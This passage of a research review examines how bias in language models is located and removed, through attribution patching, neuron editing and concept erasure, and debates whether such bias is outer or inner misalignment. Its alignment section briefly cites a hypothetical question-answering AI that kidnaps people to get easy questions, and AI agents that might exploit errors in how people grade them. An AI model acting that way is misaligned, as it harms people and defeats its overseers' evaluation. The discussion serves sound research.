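Prama and colleagues used edge attribution patching to study bias in favour of one's own group. Their prompts assigned the model an identity and asked it to complete a sentence, as in "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". They wrote 660 prompts with 165 identities, and made a second version of each with "they" or "them". Each prompt was matched with one that replaced the identity with the meaningless word "abc". The bias score was the probability of positive words among the model's most likely next words, minus the probability of negative ones.

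To test whether a few edges carry the bias, the researchers disabled every edge except the 30 with the highest attribution scores. The table gives the full model's score, the change after this step, and the share of the score that remained, assuming that the change was a decrease:

| Model | "We": full score | Change | Share left | "They": full score | Change | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
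| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.168 | 39% | 0.293 | 0.203 | 31% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.214 | 14% | 0.289 | 0.220 | 24% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 | 19% | 0.246 | 0.209 | 15% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 | 36% | 0.267 | 0.190 | 29% |

Prama and colleagues describe the recovered portion as substantial, and it is large for 30 edges, which are less than 0.1% of the edges in any of the models. But between 61% and 86% of the score was lost, so most of the measured behaviour depends on edges outside those 30.

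They also report that removing the top 1% to 5% of edges eliminated most of the signal, often more than 90%. However, they measured the signal by attribution score, which they had also used to rank the edges, so removing the highest-scoring edges should remove much of the total.

A larger problem is that the bias score measures how positive the next word is in one kind of prompt, not the difference between "we" and "they". The edges may therefore help produce positive words about any group. The published scores are higher for "they" than for "we" in all four models, which by the score's definition would mean more positive next words for "they". The evidence for the expected bias toward "we" comes from 30-token continuations, where the average sentiment was 0.057 to 0.108 higher after "we". A search based on the difference between paired "we" and "they" prompts would better test where that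 bias comes from.

### Whether the components stay the same

Prama and colleagues also debiased the four models by fine-tuning them on instructions and then applying preference training, and compared the 300 highest-ranked edges before and after. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies of the models on the complete works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the prompts.

After debiasing, 98% of the edges in GPT-2 Small stayed the same, but none of the top edges for the "we" prompts in Llama-3 8B did. It is hard to conclude from this that debiasing dismantled the mechanism in the larger model, because the Shakespeare control, which was unrelated training, also replaced many edges. Only about half of Llama-3's edges remained after the control, as did 10% of GPT-2 Large's edges for "they" and 2% of Llama-2's edges for "we". Even 2% is more than chance, since two random sets of 300 edges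 in the Llama models would share about 0.05%.

Llama-3's result for "we" is the best candidate for an effect specific to debiasing, since training on Shakespeare changed those edges much less. Even so, 84% of the edges in a ranking based on both kinds of prompt remained after debiasing. To check how stable the rankings are without any training, a researcher could split the prompts in half, rank the edges for each half and measure the overlap.

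An earlier study, *What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022), found a similar pattern in debiased copies of GPT-2 small. Jeoung and Diesner trained one copy on Wikipedia text with CDA and another with more dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. They then repeated the mediation analysis with sentences about engineers and other workers. The average total effect fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with CDA and to 1.86 with dropout. But the dropout copy did slightly worse than the original on CrowS-Pairs.

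The neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the first two layers, including the layer of word vectors, and these layers also changed most. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that the associations behind the bias may originate there. The method can also be expected to produce large effects in the first layers no matter where the model forms the stereotype. The two sentences differ in only one word, so at the start of the model the whole difference between them is in that word's vector. Patching this entire vector would amount to replacing "engineer" with "woman".

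The most influential attention heads also changed. The top three were in the first layer of the original model, and in the second and sixth layers after CDA. But when the original model was fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, without any debiasing, the top three were in the eleventh layer. This fine-tuning also reduced the total effect to 0.12, far below the result of either debiasing method. At that level, changing "engineer" to "woman" raised the ratio of "she" to "he" by only 12%. Jeoung and Diesner infer that fine-tuning alone can reduce bias. However, the model had probably lost much of its ability to match a pronoun to its subject, which would shrink the total effect whether or not the stereotype remained.

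Components can also change roles during pretraining. In *The Birth of Bias*, Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) followed a small LSTM, an older type of language model, through 40 passes over about 90 million words of Wikipedia. At first, the best indicator of gender shifted among several entries of the word vectors. About 30% of the way through the first pass, one entry became the best indicator and remained so. After four passes, a classifier using only this entry could tell words like "son" from words like "daughter" with about 90% accuracy, compared with about 93% for the full vector.

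This single entry mainly distinguished female words from all others, while information about male words was spread over the other entries. When van der Wal and colleagues removed one gender direction from the word vectors, measured bias fell sharply for stereotypically female occupations but rose for stereotypically male ones. After three rounds of removal, bias in the model's sentence representations had fallen with little harm to its predictions. The same procedure worked much less well on a copy saved after the first training pass, when gender was less concentrated. An edit to one location may therefore work at one stage of training and fail at another.

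### Removing the components

The most direct use of a located component is to disable it and see whether the bias goes away. Prama and colleagues patched the top 1% of edges with activations from the matched prompts and compared the result with patching the same number of random edges. They also measured accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses a sensible ending for a passage:

| Model | Fall in bias score, ranked edges | Fall in bias score, random edges | Fall in HellaSwag, ranked edges | Fall in HellaSwag, random edges |
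|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.24% | 1.62% | 7.00% | 5.45% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.76% | 5.69% | 23.68% | 28.95% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.41% | 6.27% | 64.23% | 65.57% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.60% | 9.88% | 53.98% | 50.44% |

The ranked edges had two to four times as much effect on the bias score as the random ones, so the ranking contains information about what drives the score. But even in Llama-3, 64% of the score remained after the researchers patched more than 5,000 edges.

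Both interventions severely damaged the models. Depending on the model, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about 440 to 101,000 points after patching the ranked edges, and by about 8,000 to 1.6 million after patching random ones. The increase was larger with random edges in all four models. Prama and colleagues conclude that the pathways behind the bias are entangled with general language ability, but establishing this would require the ranked edges to do more harm than the random ones. The results mainly show that replacing so many activations breaks a model, whichever edges are chosen.

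Editing individual neurons does less damage if the researcher chooses them carefully. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) examined how Llama-7B continues "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a". They found "gender neurons" whose coefficients change sign between the two sentences. One, in an attention head in layer 18, favours words like "himself" when its coefficient is positive (0.38 for the guard) and "herself" when it is negative (−0.41 for the nurse).

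Yu and Ananiadou's search also found "general neurons", which respond to the marker at the start of every input and seem to support predictions of all kinds. Setting two of these neurons to zero cut accuracy from 63.5% to 31.5% in reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% in arithmetic. The model began to answer "3+5=" with 1. The same two neurons ranked among the ten most important for gender bias across 1,000 test sentences. Ranking components by their effect on a biased output therefore also picks out components that affect almost every output, even when the effect is averaged over many biased sentences.

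Yu and Ananiadou filtered out such neurons by excluding any that acted mainly at the start marker and testing the rest on arithmetic as well as gender. The table compares this selection with an unfiltered ranking and with fine-tuning on sentences that contradict stereotypes. The StereoSet score here combines a lack of stereotyping with a preference for meaningful sentences, so higher is better. The WinoGender gap measures how much the model's predictions differ between male and female versions of a sentence, so lower is better.

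| Change to Llama-7B | StereoSet | WinoGender gap | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| 50 neurons, with the filter | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| 50 neurons, without the filter | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |

The careful edit preserved the model's abilities but reduced bias only modestly. The unfiltered edit scored far better on both bias measures but left the model unable to add. Someone who reported only the bias measures would therefore recommend the unfiltered edit. Fine-tuning reduced bias more than the careful edit did, but made the model somewhat worse at reading.

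The components identified also depend on the search method. Yu and Ananiadou ranked attention heads by their contribution to the final prediction, and then by how much bias fell when they disabled each head. Only four heads appeared in the top 20 of both lists. The first method found mostly heads in the second half of the model, while the second found heads throughout.

### Whether location predicts where to edit

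All these methods assume that the place where a model holds an association is the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption for facts, using a language model called GPT-J and 652 facts that it knew. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Random noise in the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers:

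tracing effect = p(Seattle | noise, with activations restored) − p(Seattle | noise)

A large effect suggests that the restored activations contain the fact. The researchers then used the editing method ROME to change the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would give a specified false answer. They repeated this at several layers and measured what fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability each edit achieved.

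The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%, so knowing where a fact appeared to be stored barely helped in choosing where to edit it. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). Other editing methods, models and measures of success gave similar results.

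Edits achieved an average of more than 96% of the possible increase at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for location to explain. This is probably because each layer adds to a vector that later layers use. An edit at layer 6 can add a signal for the false answer that is strong enough to outweigh the signal for the true answer, even if the model normally retrieves the true answer at layer 17. If so, a successful edit shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that the original fact was stored there.

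The same reasoning should apply to a stereotype. Fine-tuning a head to favour "he" after "nurse" could override an association that other components still supply. The results of Chintam and colleagues fit this in part, since random heads did as well as the selected ones on WinoBias. On CrowS-Pairs, though, only the selected heads helped, so location mattered there. Hase and colleagues also forced a new answer to a single question, whereas debiasing has to weaken an association across many occupations and leave the model able to use "she" for a queen. The neuron results suggest that the choice of component matters a great deal for preserving such correct uses of gender.

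Fine-tuning each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately on the same balanced sentences would more closely match the experiment by Hase and colleagues. One could then check whether fine-tuning the heads with the largest indirect effects also reduces bias the most, and whether this holds on prompts not used in the search.

### What "resides in" can mean

Patching supports the claim that changing a component changes the biased behaviour more than changing a comparable component does. This is narrower than the claim that the bias resides in the component, which, taken literally, suggests that the bias is stored there and that removing the component would remove it. Other components may have the same effect, and the important ones may be different after more training or with different prompts.

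This narrower sense is still useful if the researcher states the conditions. A researcher who claims that "gender bias resides in ten heads of GPT-2 small" should specify the prompts, the model version, how they changed the heads and which random heads they used for comparison. To claim that the ten heads are the only source, they also need to disable those heads and find that the bias is gone while the model can still choose the right pronoun for a king or a queen.

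## Inferring specification failure or learned structure from the results

A developer who corrects the data behind a biased model might reason that if the correction removes the bias, the specification was at fault, and if the bias survives in the representations, it is learned structure. A single result seldom justifies either conclusion. Most results are compatible with several explanations, and it takes another test to separate them:

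| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the pretraining text reduces the bias, and a matched control does not | The edited property is a cause | Whether the edit removed the association or only counteracted it | Replace gendered pronouns with "they" and train from the start |
| Editing the fine-tuning data reduces the bias, but retraining the last layer on biased data restores it | The representations can still support the bias | Whether the retraining data taught the association afresh | Retrain the last layer of an untreated model and of one with random parameters |
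| Editing the data changes little | Almost nothing by itself | Whether the edit was too narrow, the weights lost their effect or another source supplied the association | Combine two starting models with two versions of the data |
| The bias falls, but a fresh probe still detects the group | Group information is available | Whether the model uses it, and whether that use is legitimate | Erase the information and measure the behaviour again |
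| The bias falls in one question format but not in another | The model learned something specific to the format | Whether both formats ask for the same judgement | Train on some formats and test on others |
| Erasing a concept reduces the bias more than a matched control does | The model used the concept or something correlated with it | Where the model learned it | Repeat the erasure on models trained on edited data |
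| Erasure defeats a fresh probe, but the bias stays | The model relies on something the probe cannot detect | Whether this is a nonlinear form of the concept, another pathway or a different feature | Use a stronger probe, then erase at every layer |
| Changing one component reduces the bias more than changing a comparable one | The component influences the biased behaviour | Whether the model stores the association there | Disable the component and check ordinary uses of gender as well |
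| Data and labels are correct, but the bias remains | The cause lies outside the part of the data that someone corrected | Whether it is proxy cues, earlier training or the learning algorithm | Change each of these separately and then together |

### A data fix also changes what the model learns

The trouble with the first half of the inference is that data and learned structure are not rival causes. Let D be the training data with its labels and objective, θ₀ the parameters at the start of training, and a the settings of the learning algorithm. Training, T, turns these into the finished parameters θ, and the finished model has some amount of bias b:

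θ = T(D, θ₀, a)

b = B(θ)

A data edit changes the training data D and retrains the model, while erasure changes the finished model and leaves D alone. D can affect the bias only through the parameters θ, so a data edit that works must have changed the learned structure. Suppose that swapping pronouns in a corpus reduces the gap between male and female surgeons from 20 points to 8. Then the text and the features that the original model learned from it were both causes of the bias. The original model still has those features, so its users won't benefit from the corrected corpus until someone retrains it.

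Where a bias came from is therefore a different question from what sustains it now. In their study of cognitive biases, Itzhak and colleagues similarly distinguish latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, which is how that bias appears in its outputs. They assume that the random seed used in fine-tuning affects only the observed bias. Their evidence for a stable underlying pattern is moderate. Bias scores averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the developers' own fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They measured only outputs, so the latent bias remains a hypothesis.

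### Information that remains may be unused or legitimate

Information that remains in a model after debiasing does not by itself show that the model learned the wrong thing, because the information may be unused or legitimate. The more worrying possibility is misgeneralisation, in which a model trained on correct examples learns a rule that gives wrong answers on new ones. Evidence for misgeneralisation has to show that the remaining information affects a judgement it should not affect.

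Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, looked for such an effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two other models. They supplied openings with no gender in them, such as "My friend is a nurse", and collected 60 continuations for each occupation. Another language model labelled each continuation as female, male or neutral. The score for an occupation is

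bias = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

If μ is the average score across occupations, the overall measure, called polarisation, is the average of

|bias − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

For the same openings, the researchers also measured how far the final token's vector lay along a gender direction. They then fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples chosen to reduce gender bias.

After fine-tuning, Llama's score for electricians moved from −0.90 to −0.17. But its occupation vectors were still spread out along the gender direction more than chance would explain, judging by a comparison with 200 random directions. Their order along that direction still matched the bias in the original model's outputs about as well as before.

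The researchers then removed the gender direction from every token at every layer. In the original model, this reduced polarisation from 0.44 to 0.08. When they told the fine-tuned model to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s, its polarisation rose back to 0.39, and removing the direction then reduced it to 0.11. So the fine-tuned model still contained the information and could still use it.

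The 1950s instruction is a weak test of unfairness because it calls for stereotypes, and a fair model with some knowledge of history would supply them. The bedtime stories are better evidence because nothing in their prompts called for a stereotype. Fine-tuning reduced polarisation in short reading texts for language learners from 0.28 to 0.08, but did not reduce the bias in bedtime stories about the same occupations.

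The score can also exaggerate the improvement, because it treats neutral continuations like an equal mix of female and male ones. With 60 continuations, 35 male and 25 female ones give a score of −0.17, but so do 10 male, no female and 50 neutral ones, even though every gendered continuation in the second set still makes the electrician a man. Bouchouchi and colleagues report that continuations became more neutral after fine-tuning, so neutral continuations probably account for some of the improvement.

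Even the stories do not establish misgeneralisation. The researchers corrected the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining text, so the surviving association may accurately reflect that text.

### When the data and labels are correct

Bias that remains after someone has corrected a model's data and labels is more informative, because the obvious fault in the specification is gone. The first check is whether the data really are correct. Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, points out that resampling and reweighting require a developer to know which features cause the bias and have labels for all of them, including every proxy. This is rarely possible with text, images or video, so in practice developers correct data only for the features they thought to measure.

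*On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* notes that people also have to decide which of several conflicting definitions of fairness to prioritize. A dataset that meets one definition may fail another, so a developer has to choose a definition before asking whether the specification failed.

To look for proxy cues, one can train a classifier to predict gender from the corrected biographies of people in a single occupation. Any feature the classifier relies on is a candidate proxy. Balancing that feature and retraining the main model will show whether the feature contributes to the gap.

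To test the influence of earlier training, one can keep the corrected data and change the starting model. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) compared the multilingual model mBERT with the Bengali model BanglaBERT after fine-tuning both on several Bengali datasets. The direction of gender bias sometimes changed with the dataset, as expected if the data were responsible. But the datasets alone did not explain other cases, and fine-tuning changed BanglaBERT's biases more readily than mBERT's. Changing the starting model can change many things at once, however. Itzhak and colleagues list the mix of texts, filtering, sampling and tokenization as parts of pretraining that might each contribute.

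The learning algorithm is the hardest of the three to isolate, and it is the main subject of Hooker's article. She argues that a model does more than reflect its dataset, because choices about architecture, loss function and training length affect which groups it makes more errors on. Networks tend to learn rare and difficult examples late, so stopping training early leaves more errors on rare groups. Compression, which shrinks a network by removing parameters or storing them less precisely, preserves accuracy on common cases but lowers it on rare ones. Privacy techniques that limit each training update and add noise to it can have a similar effect. In experiments Hooker cites, they reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for people who tweet in African American English.

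This evidence counts strongly against the view that data are the only cause. It does not show that an algorithm produces societal bias from well-balanced data, because the effects fall on groups or features that are rare in the training set. Hooker describes the harm as a product of both data and design. The experiments also concern unequal error rates rather than stereotyped associations, and compression might lead a model to miss more female surgeons without making it more likely to associate nurses with women.

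Researchers can test for a design effect by changing a single setting, such as the number of passes through the data. They can also compare a compressed model with the full version and have people inspect the examples on which the two models disagree. Hooker recommends this comparison because it draws attention to difficult cases without requiring labels for every group.

### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. A recruitment firm fine-tunes a pretrained language model to recognise biographies of surgeons. It trains five models with different random seeds for each condition and tests them all on the same carefully labelled biographies. The gap is the percentage of male surgeons the model recognises minus the percentage of female surgeons it recognises.

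1. **First measurement.** The model recognises 80% of the men and 62% of the women, a gap of 18 points.
2. **Data and labels.** An audit finds that annotators had labelled some female surgeons as nurses. The firm corrects the labels and adds biographies until women make up half of both the surgeons and the non-surgeons. The gap falls to 11 points. As a matched control, the firm instead adds the same number of biographies with the original gender balance and the original rate of labelling errors, and the gap is 17 points.
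3. **Proxy cues and earlier training.** In the corrected data, the women are more often paediatric surgeons and the men are more often orthopaedic surgeons. The firm makes a second dataset of the same size, in which the specialisms are balanced. It also obtains a version of the starting model that its supplier pretrained on text with half the gendered sentences swapped. It then tries all four combinations:

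| | Specialisms as found | Specialisms balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Original starting model | 11 points | 8 points |
| Starting model with swapped text | 9 points | 4 points |

4. **Learning algorithm.** The firm had stopped training after three passes through the data. With ten passes, the remaining gap of 4 points falls to 1, and it falls for every seed. On the original, uncorrected data, the longer training only reduces the gap from 18 points to 17.
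5. **Representations.** The firm returns to the model with corrected data and a gap of 11 points, and erases gender from its vectors within each occupation. A fresh probe then does no better than chance on new biographies, and the gap falls to 5 points. Removing random directions, with an equally large change to the vectors, leaves it at 11.

Overall accuracy hardly changes in any condition, so worse performance does not explain the smaller gaps.

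Compared with the control, correcting the labels and the gender balance removes 6 points from the gap. After that, balancing the specialisms alone removes 3 more points, and changing the starting model alone removes 2. Making both changes removes 7, more than the 5 expected if their effects added up. As in the toxicity experiment by Steed and colleagues, each source of bias partly compensates when the other is removed. The effect of longer training also depends on the rest of the set-up. It removes 1 point from the original gap but 3 points after the other corrections.

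The 6 points that erasure removes do not belong in this sum, because they may already be counted in the estimates for specialisms and earlier training. Erasure affects the route by which the associations reach the model's answers, whatever their origin.

In this firm's model, the data correction worked, which suggests a specification failure, and erasure also worked, which suggests learned structure. A better verdict than either is that faulty labels and an unbalanced dataset caused part of the bias, that differences in specialism and the pretraining text helped sustain the rest, and that gender information in the vectors carried much of it. If the supplier's alternative model is available, the firm should use it with the corrected data, balanced specialisms and longer training. If not, the firm should test whether erasure reduces bias further once the specialisms are balanced.

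### How definitions of misalignment classify the same model

Specification failure and learned structure correspond only roughly to outer and inner misalignment, and the definitions of those terms vary. The firm's model still has an 11-point gap after the firm has corrected the labels and gender balance.

One approach compares what the designers want, the objective they build into training, and the objective that best describes the finished model's behaviour. The failure is outer if the built-in objective differs from what the designers want, and inner if the model's behaviour differs from the built-in objective. Applying this distinction requires deciding what the objective would have been for biographies outside the training set. If the auditors would have labelled them correctly, the model departs from its objective whenever it misclassifies a female surgeon, and the failure is inner.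 If the firm's usual annotators would have labelled them, they would have labelled some female surgeons as nurses, and the failure is at least partly outer. Either choice is somewhat artificial, since labels that nobody supplied cannot have influenced the model.

Another approach is to classify the failure by whether the feedback on the actual training data was bad. The corrected labels are all accurate, so the failure seems to be inner. But good feedback might also have to discourage right answers reached for bad reasons. By that standard, the feedback was bad and the failure was outer, because training rewards the model for recognising an orthopaedic surgeon even if it relied on the word "he".

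The conclusion may also depend on how one divides responsibility between the objective and the training process. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* gives the example of a question-answering system that kidnaps people and makes them ask easy questions. One could blame the reward for failing to forbid kidnapping, or the training process for failing to generalise from a sensible reward. The post advises stating this division first. For the surgeon model, that means deciding whether the objective should have required equal recognition of women and men.

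| Basis of the definition | Assumption | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen counterfactual | The auditors would have labelled new biographies | Inner |
| Chosen counterfactual | The usual annotators would have labelled them | Partly outer |
| Feedback on the training data | Accurate labels are enough | Inner |
| Feedback on the training data | Feedback must also discourage reliance on gender | Outer |
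| Division of responsibility | Training should generalise from correct examples | Inner |
| Division of responsibility | The objective should require equal recognition | Outer |

The model is the same in every row. Looking for the main cause would not settle the matter either, because the remaining gap has several causes that affect one another. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, says that classifying failures as inner or outer can be difficult and inconsistent in practice, partly because one kind can lead to the other.

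Hubinger and colleagues' strict 2019 definition of inner misalignment fits societal bias worst of all, because a stereotyped association is not an objective. A language model that predicts "he" after "the surgeon said that" has no goal of keeping women out of surgery. If "he" is the more common continuation in its training text, the training objective rewards that prediction.

Proxy alignment and proxy cues are easy to confuse because of their names. *Large Language Model Alignment* describes proxy alignment as a type of inner failure in which a model optimises an objective of its own instead of the intended one. A classifier that uses a proxy cue, such as "husband", to help predict an occupation is still serving the objective its developers gave it. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that developers might avoid the inner alignment problem by preventing models from becoming optimisers,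 but a model that never becomes an optimiser can still have stereotypes.

### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, classifies many supposed inner alignment failures as outer ones. He holds that outer alignment requires any system that performs well in training to also perform well in use. His example is birth control. Evolution selected humans for reproduction in an environment without contraceptive pills, where wanting birth control did not hinder reproduction, but in the modern environment it does. Although humans have goals of their own, Wentworth calls this an outer failure because success in the old environment was a poor guide to success in the new one.

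His general argument can be applied to a classifier. Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest possible loss on the training data:

θ* = argmin E[loss(θ)] over the training data

If the biased model has the same loss as θ*, the data and objective did not rule it out, and the failure is outer. If its loss is higher, the learning algorithm failed to find a better model, and only then can the failure be inner.

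The argument usefully suggests comparing the training losses of more and less biased models. In the invented case, if ten passes gave a lower loss as well as a smaller gap, the last 3 points would count as imperfect optimisation. But large networks can often fit their training data in many ways, some more biased than others, and the algorithm's design influences which one they learn. Under Wentworth's definition, the whole result is an outer failure, which obscures the design choices that Hooker wants developers to examine.

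Defining outer alignment by the objective alone can reverse the classification. Hubinger later defined it by whether a model that optimises the loss function would be desirable. A classifier that made no errors on any biography would recognise every female surgeon, so by this standard the firm's objective seems acceptable and the 11-point gap is not an outer failure. Wentworth would call most of the same gap an outer failure because he includes the training data. They disagree about where to draw the boundary, and no experiment on the model can resolve that.

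Turner rejects the decomposition for most purposes. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he criticises a strategy that first expresses what people want in a loss function and then tries to make an AI care only about that function. He thinks both steps are extremely hard and unnecessary. Most of his argument concerns AI agents that plan and might exploit errors in how people grade them, and a biography classifier does neither.

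Part of the argument does apply to debiasing. Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like it. Counterfactual data augmentation works the same way. A corpus in which half the surgeons are women doesn't describe most countries accurately, but training on it may still produce a fairer model. It is therefore more useful to ask what the data do to the model than whether they accurately express the designers' goal.

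Turner prefers Hubinger's "training stories", in which developers describe the model they hope to get and explain why training should produce it. The recruitment firm might write that its model will recognise surgeons from mentions of operations and qualifications, because these predict the occupation equally well for women and men in the corrected data. The firm's erasure test would show that this story was wrong.

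Turner accepts that the language of inner and outer alignment has some uses, and it can still be a helpful reminder to check both the training signal and the finished model. But the taxonomy was not designed for societal bias, and no published work seems to apply all of it directly to such bias. Korbak comes close in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). He counts the perpetuation of social biases among the failures of language models trained to imitate internet text, and uses "alignment" for the problem of specifying an objective that represents the designers' goal, which he says is similar to outer alignment. He does not sort biases into outer and inner types.

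*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws a looser connection between societal bias and misaligned AI. It notes that a widely used web corpus tends to discuss Arab people more negatively, and that models trained on it reflect this. It suggests that stories about dangerous AI could influence models in a similar way, and that developers might filter them out. This proposal does not depend on whether either problem is inner or outer.

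A classification by stage of development is more practical for recording the results of debiasing tests. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2019) considers problems that arise in data collection, model development and deployment. The recruitment firm could list the labelling errors under data collection and the decision to stop training early under model development. If the bias returned when another team later reused the classifier, the firm would list that under deployment.
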